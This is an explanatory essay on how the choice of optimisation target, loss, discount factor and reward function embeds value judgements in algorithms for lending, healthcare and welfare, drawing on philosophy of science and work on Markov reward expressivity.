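# Reward functions as value choices: how the target an algorithm optimises shapes the people it acts on

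## What are an optimisation target and a feedback loop?

An optimisation target is a quantity that an algorithm maximises or minimises. Banks use such algorithms to decide who gets a loan, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and social media companies use them to order the posts in a feed. Somebody had to choose the quantity first, which might be profit for the bank, predicted medical costs for the hospital, or clicks for the social media company. Engineers also call the target the objective, or a reward function when it scores actions taken over time.

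A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. For example, a bank that refuses someone a loan also stops that person from building the repayment history that the bank will look at next time.

The mathematics of optimising a target is older than machine learning. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) trace its rise to the Second World War, when American and Soviet mathematicians and economists looked for the best large-scale plans on limited budgets, for problems ranging from wood production to the allocation of air forces.

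### Decision, target and constraints

An optimisation problem has a decision (what the decision-maker can vary), a target, and usually some constraints, which are conditions the decision must meet regardless of its effect on the target.

Suppose a small lender has five applicants, each asking for £10,000. The lender earns £1,000 if a borrower repays and loses £5,000 if the borrower defaults. It has an estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. All the figures are invented.

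| Applicant | Chance of repaying | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.98 | £880 |
| Ben | 0.95 | £700 |
| Carla | 0.90 | £400 |
| Dev | 0.85 | £100 |
| Ella | 0.70 | −£800 |

The decision is a yes or no for each of the five applicants, the target is total expected profit, and the constraint is the cash available to lend. With £30,000, the lender does best by lending to Ana, Ben and Carla, for an expected profit of £1,980. With £40,000, it would add Dev and expect £2,080. More cash wouldn't change the decision, because a loan to Ella loses money on average.

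In symbols, the general form that Laufer and colleagues give is:

maximise f(x)

subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k, and hⱼ(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, l

Here x is the decision, written as a list of numbers, and f is the target. Each g sets a limit that x must stay within, and each h is an equation that x must satisfy exactly. The decisions that meet all these constraints make up the feasible set, and the solution is the feasible x with the highest f(x). For the lender, x has five entries, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and f(x) = 880x₁ + 700x₂ + 400x₃ + 100x₄ − 800x₅. The £30,000 budget becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ − 3 ≤ 0. The equations xⱼ(1 − xⱼ) = 0 force each entry to be 0 or 1. Minimising a quantity, such as cost, fits the same form because it is equivalent to maximising the negative of that quantity.

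Unlike a target, a constraint only separates the decisions that meet it from those that don't. It gives no reason to prefer one decision that meets it over another. If the lender had £50,000 and wanted to serve as many people as possible without expecting a loss, it would approve all five applicants, because its expected profit of £1,280 would be above zero. If it had the same £50,000 but its target were profit, it would turn Ella away.

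Neither version accounts for how the applicants fare. A target that did would need a rule for combining individuals' gains and losses in welfare into one judgement about the group. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function.

### Three kinds of target

A single lending system can contain several optimisations, each with its own target.

In practice, the chances of repayment in the table would come from a predictive model, and fitting that model is also an optimisation. Here the decision is which numbers to use inside the model, and the target is a quantity to minimise, called the loss. To fit a straight line to a cloud of points, for example, the procedure chooses the slope and intercept that minimise the loss, which is usually the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the points.

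A loss function is a rule for scoring how bad each prediction error is. Under squared loss, a model that gives a borrower a 0.9 chance of repaying incurs a loss of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 if the borrower repays and (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81 if the borrower defaults. Training is a search for the model with the smallest average loss over past borrowers. Squared loss treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size alike, although a default costs this lender five times what a repaid loan earns. Laufer and colleagues note that modellers sometimes choose a loss simply because it is easy to compute with.

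**The score for ranking or allocating.** To turn predictions into decisions, the lender needs a policy, which is a rule that maps what the system observes to a decision. The simplest policy is to approve anyone whose predicted chance of repaying, p, reaches a cut-off. This lender breaks even where 1,000p = 5,000(1 − p), so the cut-off is five-sixths, or about 0.83. Dev reaches it, but Ella does not. When money is short, the lender can instead rank the applicants by p and lend from the top until the money runs out.

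A lender can rank applicants by a score other than the model's prediction, such as expected profit. If one applicant has a 0.98 chance of repaying and wants £1,000, and another has a 0.95 chance and wants £10,000 on the same terms, the expected profits are £88 and £700. Ranking by expected profit instead of the chance of repaying therefore reverses their order without changing the model.

Social media feeds also use ranking scores, many of which are based on predictions of engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, comments, shares and viewing time. Engagement is evidence of people's revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), which may differ from their stated preferences (what they say they want).

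In reinforcement learning, a system takes a series of actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns a policy that makes the total reward large. The usual total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one step later. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With yearly steps and γ = 0.9, a pound that arrives in ten years counts for about 35 pence today. With γ = 0.99 it counts for about 90 pence, and with γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts.

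The discount factor, γ, can determine a decision by itself. Suppose that a small starter loan to someone with no credit history loses £50 on average in its first year, then brings in £30 of further business in each of the next two. At γ = 0.9 the total is −50 + 27 + 24.30, or £1.30, so the loan is just worth making. At γ = 0.8 the same forecasts give a total of −£6.80, so the policy should be to refuse the loan.

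### Construct, proxy and label

So far the lender has used a "chance of repaying", a phrase that hides some choices. The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy. Creditworthiness is a construct, meaning the thing people care about, which is rarely recorded directly. Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, link it to qualities such as trustworthiness, reliability and financial stability, and point out that nobody can measure these directly.

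The lender therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct, such as repayment within two years. To train a model, it also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here, the label is a database flag showing whether each past borrower defaulted. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) illustrates the distinction between a construct and its measurement with a school exam, which assigns a number to the construct of mathematical ability.

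*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls the whole step from a real-world goal to a prediction task "problem formulation". Its example is a bank that predicts creditworthiness by predicting the probability of a missed payment. Passi and Barocas (2019) observe in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that often nobody has measured the desired outcome well, so the people who build the model have to settle for what the records contain.

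Credit scores show how specific a label can be. According to VantageScore's *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017), scores based on American credit-bureau data predict whether a person will fall 90 days or more behind on any obligation in the next 24 months. FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2* explains that the developers of the rival FICO score also compare people's credit behaviour at two points 24 months apart. Neither the 90 days nor the 24 months follows from the meaning of creditworthiness. Creditors have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) cites this choice as an example of uncertainty even where the outcome to predict might seem obvious.

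The flag can also differ somewhat from what a lender would mean by default. Hardt and Recht describe a public Federal Reserve dataset that codes people as having defaulted if they were 90 days late on one or more accounts, or had a new collection-agency account or a public-record item. Under that coding, a borrower who repaid one lender in full still counts as having defaulted if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card held elsewhere, while someone who repeatedly pays 80 days late may not.

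"Target" has two meanings that are easily confused. Machine-learning researchers often use "target variable" for the label, the outcome that a model predicts. The target of an optimisation problem is the quantity to maximise or minimise. When a lender trains a model on flags that mark which loans defaulted, the flag is the label and the average prediction error is the optimisation target.

### Open and closed loops

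"Open-loop" and "closed-loop" come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems that change over time. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) apply the terms to automated decisions in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. In an open-loop system, information flows only from inputs to outputs. In a closed-loop system, the output returns as an input to one or more parts of the system.

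A weather forecast is close to a pure open loop. A forecaster uses readings of pressure, temperature and humidity to predict a 70 per cent chance of rain. People may carry umbrellas, but the forecast does not affect whether it rains. The weather service can then check the forecast against the rainfall and use the new data to improve its model, but this does not close the loop, because the same data would have arrived whatever the forecast had been. Pagan and colleagues class such a case as an open-loop system with memory. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026), a review of 84 works, likewise finds feedback loops less common in weather prediction than in product recommendation or medical diagnosis. The contrast weakens over longer periods because, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) points out, climate forecasts shape policies that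 affect later weather.

Suppose a lender approves a loan applicant with a predicted 0.84 chance of repaying and refuses another with a 0.82 chance, because its cut-off falls between them. If the approved borrower repays, their credit score rises; if they default, it falls. The refused applicant gets no chance to add a repaid loan to their record. If both apply again two years later, the gap between their files may well be wider, partly because of the lender's own decision. That decision also shapes the lender's data, which now include an outcome only for the approved applicant. Feedback loops can also run through other parts of the system, such as the mix of people who apply.

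A prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe a bank whose model rates an applicant as high risk. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes the repayments harder to meet, and the applicant defaults. Prediction that changes the outcomes it predicts when people act on it is called performative prediction.

The worry goes back at least to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it described. He thought this set social forecasts apart from forecasts of natural events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount this history in *Performative Prediction* and add that a prediction can help make itself true or false. A site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A navigation service that predicts light traffic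 on a road sends drivers there, which makes the traffic heavier.

Performative prediction and feedback loops often occur together, but they are separate. The higher interest rate changes the outcome whether or not anyone records the outcome. It becomes part of a loop only when the bank uses the resulting default in later decisions, for instance by retraining its model on it. If the bank keeps retraining, it may reach a stable point, where retraining leaves the model unchanged because the model already fits the data it brings about, though a better model may still exist.

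Feedback can be useful, as it is in a thermostat, which is a closed-loop system. In systems theory, positive feedback amplifies a change and negative feedback dampens it, so engineers often want negative feedback. Some writers on algorithms use "positive" and "negative" to mean good and bad effects instead, an ambiguity that Pagan and colleagues criticise.

An optimisation target defines what counts as success, and a feedback loop lets a system's decisions change the evidence used to measure that success. A lender, for example, judges its system by records that the system's own decisions have affected. If a punishing interest rate pushed a borrower into default, the database will show a high-risk prediction followed by a default, and the model will look accurate.

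## Why does choosing a target involve value judgements?

Suppose a university has $20,000 a year to spend on scholarships. It can pay full tuition for one student who could not otherwise afford to attend, or offer $5,000 discounts to four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Those four will each pay the remaining $15,000, bringing in $60,000 a year. Passi and Barocas discuss this use of discounts, which American colleges call financial-aid leveraging, in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. An algorithm will recommend the four discounts if it maximises tuition revenue, and the full scholarship if it maximises the number of students who could not otherwise afford to attend.

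The example shows that the choice of target affects who gains and who loses. A stronger claim is that the university needs moral reasons to choose between the two targets, because it cannot learn from any amount of admissions data whether revenue matters more than access. A further claim is that whoever picked the target is answerable for what happens to the student who lost the place.

Whether a choice affects people, whether it needs moral reasons, and who is responsible for it are separate questions, though people often conflate them. The random seed in a lottery computer determines who wins, but nobody needs a moral reason to prefer one seed to another. A junior engineer who builds what a client ordered may be working on a choice that needs moral reasons, while the client carries most of the responsibility for it.

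### Inductive risk

The best-known argument that technical work needs moral reasons comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, did not rest it on the fact that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they bring their prejudices to the laboratory. Critics could reply that those things lie outside the scientific method. The argument concerns the method itself:

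1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as part of their work, make value judgements.

Rudner's example was a drug with a toxic ingredient. We want a great deal of evidence before accepting that the dose is not lethal, but much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Statisticians have customary standards, such as the 5 per cent significance level, but Rudner quoted a textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about them.

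Rudner concluded that accepting a hypothesis needs moral reasons. He was analysing what acceptance involves and made no claim about how scientists behave or who is to blame when they get it wrong.

Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* applies the argument to machine learning. Suppose an engineer builds a program that tells human shapes from other shapes. An accuracy of 70 per cent is a tolerable nuisance if the program switches on office lights, but the engineer should demand near perfection if it stops a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The engineer therefore cannot decide when to stop improving the program from accuracy figures alone.

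### From costs to a cut-off

For a system that flags cases, Rudner's fourth premise has an exact form. Suppose a hospital's model gives each patient a probability p of having some condition, and the hospital either flags the patient for a follow-up appointment or doesn't. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative), and count a correct decision as costing nothing. Then:

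- flagging the patient has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP
- not flagging the patient has an expected cost of p × c_FN

Flagging is at least as good when (1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN. Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP ≤ p × (c_FP + c_FN), so the rule is to flag when

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

If a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital should flag patients whose chance of having the condition is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If 100 patients each have a 25 per cent chance, flagging them all produces about 75 false alarms. Flagging none misses about 25 cases, which is as bad as 100 false alarms, so the hospital should flag them. If the chance is 15 per cent, flagging them all produces about 85 false alarms, but flagging none is only as bad as about 60, so the hospital should not flag them.

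The right cut-off depends only on how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, so the hospital has to compare the two but doesn't have to put an absolute value on either. A cut-off of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad, and a cut-off of 0.01 only if a missed case is 99 times worse. A designer who keeps the software's default of 0.5 has treated the errors as equally bad, perhaps without noticing.

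The rule assumes that the probabilities are accurate, that the costs are the same for every patient, and that the hospital can follow up everyone it flags. If the hospital has only 50 appointments, that number sets the cut-off, and whoever decided to fund 50 made the value judgement.

The lender with five applicants followed the same rule. Counting only its own losses (£1,000 for refusing a good borrower, £5,000 for a default), it refused anyone whose chance of default was at least one-sixth. If it also counted the £1,500 that a good borrower loses by being refused, and gave that loss the same weight as its own, the cut-off would rise to 2,500 / 7,500, or one-third. Ella, whose chance of default is 0.30, would then get her loan. If it also counted £2,500 for the harm that a default does to the borrower, the cut-off would fall to 2,500 / 10,000, or 0.25, and Ella would be refused again, even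 though the prediction about her had not changed.

### Weights and discount factors

Many targets add several goods together, and the weights are exchange rates between them. For example, a bus company's planning software might maximise the passenger minutes saved each day, minus 30 for every household more than 500 metres from a stop. The software would leave a household beyond that distance whenever doing so saved other passengers more than 30 minutes a day in total. With a weight of 300, the saving would have to exceed five hours.

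Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because their effect depends on the units. If a planner gives a weight of one to each minute and one to each household, cutting off a household is justified when it saves passengers two minutes a day. If the planner had measured time in hours, the same cut would have to save more than an hour. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, note that people who build welfare indices commonly set the weights equal, or derive them from how the components vary together in the data. Neither method establishes how much health is worth in terms of schooling. Even if no single number can capture everything that matters, a system that adds up goods needs some rate of exchange between them, and choosing that rate requires moral reasons when the goods belong to different people.

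The discount factor γ sets how much a later harm or benefit counts compared with the same one now. A harm 20 steps away is weighted by γ²⁰, which is about 12 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 82 per cent at γ = 0.99. At 0.9, a system will therefore accept a harm 20 steps away that is eight times as large as the benefit it gets now. The length of a step matters as much as γ. If each step is a day, a harm one year away counts for less than 3 per cent even at γ = 0.99.

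Engineers can discount later rewards for reasons other than a preference for the present. If a process has a 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, γ = 0.99 adjusts for the chance that later rewards never arrive. Engineers may also choose a lower γ to make learning more stable. But a given γ has the same effect on the policy whatever the reason for choosing it, so an engineer who lowers γ for stability still builds a system that neglects later harms. Convenience is a weak reason to give those harms less weight when they fall on people.

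### Options and constraints

An optimisation compares only the options that somebody has listed. Laufer and colleagues give the example of a regulatory fine, which a modeller might represent as a single dollar amount, although real fines result from a long bureaucratic process. A city that optimises only the size of a parking fine won't find out whether clearer signs would have worked better. Laufer and colleagues add that listing the options also involves assumptions about who has the power to decide and whether they should have it.

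Someone must also decide which values go into the target and which become constraints. Suppose a city has three possible bus networks:

| Network | Yearly profit | Low-income households near a stop |
|---|---|---|
| A | £3 million | 60% |
| B | £1 million | 75% |
| C | £0 | 90% |

A private operator that maximises profit under a contract requiring 60 per cent coverage will choose A, while a public agency that maximises coverage and must not make a loss will choose C. Laufer and colleagues use a similar comparison, without the figures, to show that two organisations can both take account of access and sound finances and still serve people very differently. A profit-maximiser tends to do the least that a constraint allows. For example, a developer who must include some rent-stabilised flats in a new tower will usually build the minimum number.

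Putting a value in the target can be a mistake too. Car makers advertise safety as their highest goal, but as Laufer and colleagues point out, the safest car is one that stays parked. A minimum standard of safety fits better, because a car also has to provide transport.

### Turning a vague goal into a target

A team formulates its problem before it sets any cut-off or weight, and Passi and Barocas watched one do this. In 2017, one of them worked for six months as a data scientist at an American company with a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or little credit history. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

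The team first defined a good lead as one that a particular dealer would finance, and planned to match each person with the dealer most likely to say yes. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so there was too little data to learn from. The company did have a credit score range for about one lead in ten, and people in the trade believed that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan. The team therefore redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The data scientist could not get the models to do much better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

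The two definitions would have treated people differently. Under the matching plan, someone with a score of 480 might have reached a dealer who had financed such people before, whereas under the 500 rule no dealer would have heard of them. But matching would also have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while the 500 rule might have sent dealers customers they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is clearly fairer. The team never debated which was fairer, and the choice followed from what data the company had and what more data would cost.

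This is one unfinished project, so the effects on borrowers are predictions, but Passi and Barocas report seeing similar dynamics in several other projects. Their account supports the claim that choosing a target needs moral reasons, since people's access to loans depended on a choice that the available data could not justify. Responsibility is harder to assign because managers, analysts and data scientists each changed the definition a little.

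Labels can involve a value judgement even when everyone agrees on what to predict. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes a 1978 experiment in which researchers exposed rats to three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next 14 years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A pathologist who calls doubtful slides cancerous will make dioxin look more dangerous, which may lead to needless regulation, while calling them healthy will make it look safer. According to Douglas, an industry-sponsored re-evaluation helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine. If engineers trained a model on such slides, the labels would already reflect how the pathologist judged doubtful cases, and changing the model's cut-off later would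 not remove those judgements.

Johnson argues, more ambitiously, that even standards that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, can bring in social values. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes. The trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism between the sexes. About 20 years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice as much as they should, and that many were unfit to drive the next morning. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity in a setting where researchers treated men as the standard case.

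But a single dose also reflected a less accurate account of how the drug works in women, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy had reason to reject it. The example better supports the claim that researchers must decide which inaccuracies are worth looking for, and inductive risk already explains why that decision needs moral reasons.

### Reading values back from decisions

If values shape decisions, we should be able to infer the values from the decisions. A cut-off of 0.2 implies that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The same reasoning works for aid. Suppose a programme can help only one of two households, at the same cost, and picks the Lopez household, which would gain 2 units of welfare, over the Garcia household, which would gain 3. The choice makes sense only if a unit of gain to the Lopez household counts at least 1.5 times as much as a unit to the Garcia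 household. If the Lopez household would gain 6 units, the choice makes sense even if its gains count for only half as much. We can therefore infer little from who is helped first until we know how much each household would benefit.

Björkegren and colleagues applied this idea to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997. It paid poor households about 197 pesos (some $20) a month on average, and ranked them by a poverty score. The programme reached 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and another 186 only in 2000, so researchers could compare households with and without the money. The analysis had two steps. Björkegren and colleagues first estimated how much each kind of household gained in consumption, children's health and school attendance. They then modelled the value of helping a household as

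w × (β₁Δv₁ + β₂Δv₂ + β₃Δv₃ + α)

Each Δv is the effect on one outcome, each β is the weight on that outcome, α is the value of giving the money regardless of its effects, and w is the weight on the household itself. A computer searched for the weights that best reproduced the actual ranking of 7,767 households. Separating w from the rest required assuming that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affected how much the household gained but not its weight w.

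Before the model allowed for differences in how much households gained from the money, the ranking favoured indigenous households, with a coefficient of 0.606 on a logarithmic scale where zero means no special priority. Indigenous households gained more, especially in consumption, and allowing for this lowered their coefficient to −0.174. The ranking therefore fits a welfare weight about a sixth lower than that of otherwise similar households. Poorer, larger and less educated households kept a higher weight. In a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, the median answers implied a small positive weight of 0.065 for indigenous households.

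The study also estimated the effects of other targets. A programme designed only to improve school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first, and cut missed school from 0.169 to 0.146 days per child a month. One designed only to raise consumption would have moved indigenous households much further up the list. These estimates are good evidence that the target affects who gains and who loses.

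The evidence about the values behind the programme is less firm. The main model uses the logarithm of consumption, so an extra peso counts for more in a poor household than in a richer one. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every peso equally, the weight on indigenous households turned positive, though it remained much smaller than the ranking alone would suggest. They also point out that officials may have had different beliefs about who would benefit. The method recovers a set of values that would justify the ranking, given the estimated benefits and the form of the model, but it can't show that anybody in the Mexican government held them.

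### Can the expert leave values to the client?

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected Rudner's first premise, that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. On this view, scientists should only assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave other people to decide what to do.

The cut-off formula makes this reply look attractive, because the modeller can supply p and the client can decide how bad each kind of error is. Johnson considers the reply in the case of COMPAS, a tool that many American judges use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. A judge might use the score to decide on bail or to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false alarm in the first use can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended, while in the second it gives someone support they didn't need. The two uses therefore call for different cut-offs on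 the same probability, and the modeller does not have to choose either.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. Others respond that real scientists don't reason like ideal probability calculators, but Johnson allows that a machine-learning system might come closer, so the exchange leaves the question open.

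Two other replies are stronger. Douglas argues that researchers cannot carry every uncertainty through to the final figure. Studies of disease, for instance, often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers. Nobody knows the error rate well enough to correct for it, so researchers have to decide whether the certificates are good enough to use. Johnson's other reply is that most machine-learning systems sort, label and act as well as report probabilities, so somebody has to build in a cut-off. A risk score reported to a judge as "low", "medium" or "high", for example, has two cut-offs.

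In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the forms in which they must report their results.

Jeffrey's objection succeeds where a client receives an accurate probability, understands it and sets the cut-off. The client must then give moral reasons for the cut-off, and the modeller has a fair defence against blame for it. The modeller cannot use this defence for the labels or for the population they chose to study. The designer of a reward function cannot use it either, because a reward function already ranks outcomes as better or worse.

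### Is a target only a tool?

Another objection is that an engineer can maximise clicks without believing that clicks are good. This is partly right. The mathematics of optimisation works equally well for any target, and as Laufer and colleagues observe, swapping "maximise" for "minimise" gives an equally "optimal" answer with the opposite result. So we should not infer a designer's beliefs from a target, and we should be careful about inferring Mexican officials' beliefs from the PROGRESA weights.

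A target affects people whatever its designer believes about it, and using it only as a tool still needs a justification. A lender might say that it maximises profit because competition and consumer law will protect borrowers. That could be a good reason, but it is a moral argument, and it fails if a gap in the law leaves borrowers unprotected.

### Are unforeseen effects choices?

Designers can leave side effects out of an optimisation problem deliberately or through carelessness. Laufer and colleagues describe a shirt company that minimises the cost of its cloth, and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The company may have known about the conditions and chosen to leave the workers out of its calculation, or it may never have checked. The optimisation problem is written the same way in both cases, so an investigator would need other evidence to test a designer's claim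 that nobody chose the side effects.

Douglas points out that we hold people responsible for unintended harm if they were negligent or reckless, as we do with drivers, and sees no good reason to exempt scientists. But it would be unfair to blame a target's designer for effects that nobody could reasonably have predicted, even if the target helped to cause them. Laufer and colleagues expect records of past failures to raise the standard of care for later designers, which would weaken the excuse of unpredictability over time. It would not have helped CarCorp's team with the 500 rule, since the exclusion of everyone below 500 followed directly from their definition of a good lead.

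## Can everything that matters be put into one number?

A planner who assigns weights to passengers' minutes and to households' access to a bus has put both on a single scale. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that this is possible for every goal. According to his reward hypothesis, "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be aptly described as maximising one quantity, the "expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", where the signal is called reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines this claim.

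A scalar is a single number, and an expected value is an average weighted by probability. The hypothesis therefore claims that one number can measure everything that matters, that only the average matters when outcomes are uncertain, and that the rewards at each time step can simply be added up.

### When preferences fit a scale

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who had worried about forecasts, worked out when numbers can represent a person's preferences under risk. Their theorem covers preferences between outcomes and also between gambles, such as a probability p of getting A and otherwise C. It has four axioms:

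1. Completeness: for any A and B, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: a person who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C with the same odds.
4. Continuity: if A is the best of three outcomes and C the worst, there is some p at which the person is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with probability p of A and otherwise C.

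Continuity makes it possible to turn a ranking into numbers. Suppose a patient ranks full recovery above a permanent limp, and a limp above paralysis. Full recovery scores 1 and paralysis scores 0. If the patient is indifferent between the limp and an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full recovery and a 10 per cent chance of paralysis, the limp scores 0.9. An operation with a 95 per cent chance of full recovery and a 5 per cent chance of paralysis scores 0.95, so the patient should have it rather than live with the limp.

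Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when outcomes can be scored on such a scale so that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected score, or expected utility. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. The scale summarises preferences the patient already has, such as preferring a limp to paralysis, but doesn't justify them.

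### Adding up over time

A utility scores a whole outcome, but a reinforcement-learning system receives rewards step by step. Bowling and colleagues therefore treat an outcome as a history, meaning a sequence of observations and actions. Given the four axioms, a designer can always set each step's reward to the change in the utility of the history so far. But the reward at step 1,000 may then depend on all 999 earlier steps, whereas engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

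Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utility, for any step t and any two futures A and B:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

When the axiom holds, u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may vary from step to step. Putting the same step before two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it. If γ is constant, applying the formula repeatedly gives the usual discounted sum of rewards.

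Painkillers are a counterexample to the axiom. A dose helps a patient who has had none today, but may harm one who had a dose ten minutes ago. The earlier dose reverses the preference between giving a dose and withholding it, so no reward that ignores the earlier dose can fit that preference.

### A simple task with no Markov reward

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some very small tasks have the same problem. In one example with two states and two actions, the system should take each action in exactly one state.

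In a version with a broadcaster, the states are a morning and an evening interview slot, and the actions are to invite party A or party B. The broadcaster wants each party to get one slot a day and doesn't mind which party gets which. Let m be the reward for a morning guest and e the reward for an evening guest.

| Morning | Evening | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | m(A) + e(B) |
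| B | A | Yes | m(B) + e(A) |
| A | A | No | m(A) + e(A) |
| B | B | No | m(B) + e(B) |

The totals for the two acceptable schedules add up to m(A) + m(B) + e(A) + e(B), and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable schedules score higher than both unacceptable ones. For example, if the broadcaster gives one point for A in the morning and one for B in the evening, A–B scores 2, but B–A scores 0, which is less than A–A's score of 1. Discounting the evening doesn't help, because the same argument applies to the discounted rewards.

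Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. They also found an efficient way to check whether a given task has one.

The usual fix is to add more information to the state. If the evening state includes the name of the morning guest, the broadcaster can give one point for inviting a guest from the other party and none for inviting one from the same party. Bowling and colleagues note that the same fix works for some goals that involve risk, such as keeping a total steady, where the best next step depends on the total so far.

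Enlarging the state makes the problem harder to compute, and someone has to judge which parts of the past matter. After 30 slots there are more than a billion possible sequences of guests. If only the number of appearances matters, the state needs just 31 values, from 0 to 30. But a broadcaster who records only the count has decided that it is fair to give one party all the slots just before an election if the other party had as many earlier.

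Recording more events doesn't solve the problem in another of Abel and colleagues' examples, where two policies differ only in a state that never occurs. Someone might prefer an official who would refuse a bribe to one who would accept it, even if nobody ever offers either official a bribe. The two officials produce identical histories, so a reward for what happens cannot distinguish between them. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that goals concern outcomes. That assumption is reasonable for many engineering tasks, but people who care about character may reject it.

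### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang's work challenges completeness, the first axiom. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's small-improvement argument with a choice between apple pie and lemon sorbet, where only taste matters:

1. The pie is neither tastier nor less tasty than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream is tastier than plain pie.
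3. Pie with whipped cream is not tastier than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. So they are not equally tasty.
5. So the pie is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the sorbet.

Giving each dessert a single score cannot reproduce this pattern. If neither dessert scores higher, their scores are equal, so anything that raises the pie's score puts it ahead.

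Chang describes the two desserts as "on a par", meaning that we can compare them, but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Parity differs from incommensurability, which is the lack of a common unit. There may be no unit for measuring both the pleasure of watching television and the value of falling in love, yet most people could easily rank them.

Goodman applies the argument to machine learning, where an objective function gives every result a single number. If two results are on a par, any such function wrongly ranks them as better, worse or equal. Goodman thinks some definitions of fairness are on a par, so people have to commit to one before an engineer can build it into a system. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) makes the related point that a designer who writes a reward function has already ruled out incomparable values,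 and should check whether that is appropriate.

Someone might object that the chooser just doesn't know which dessert is tastier. Chang replies that people who have tried both are the authority on how each tastes to them. This is fairly convincing for desserts, but less so for a hospital choosing between shorter waits and longer appointments, because its managers could easily be wrong about which matters more.

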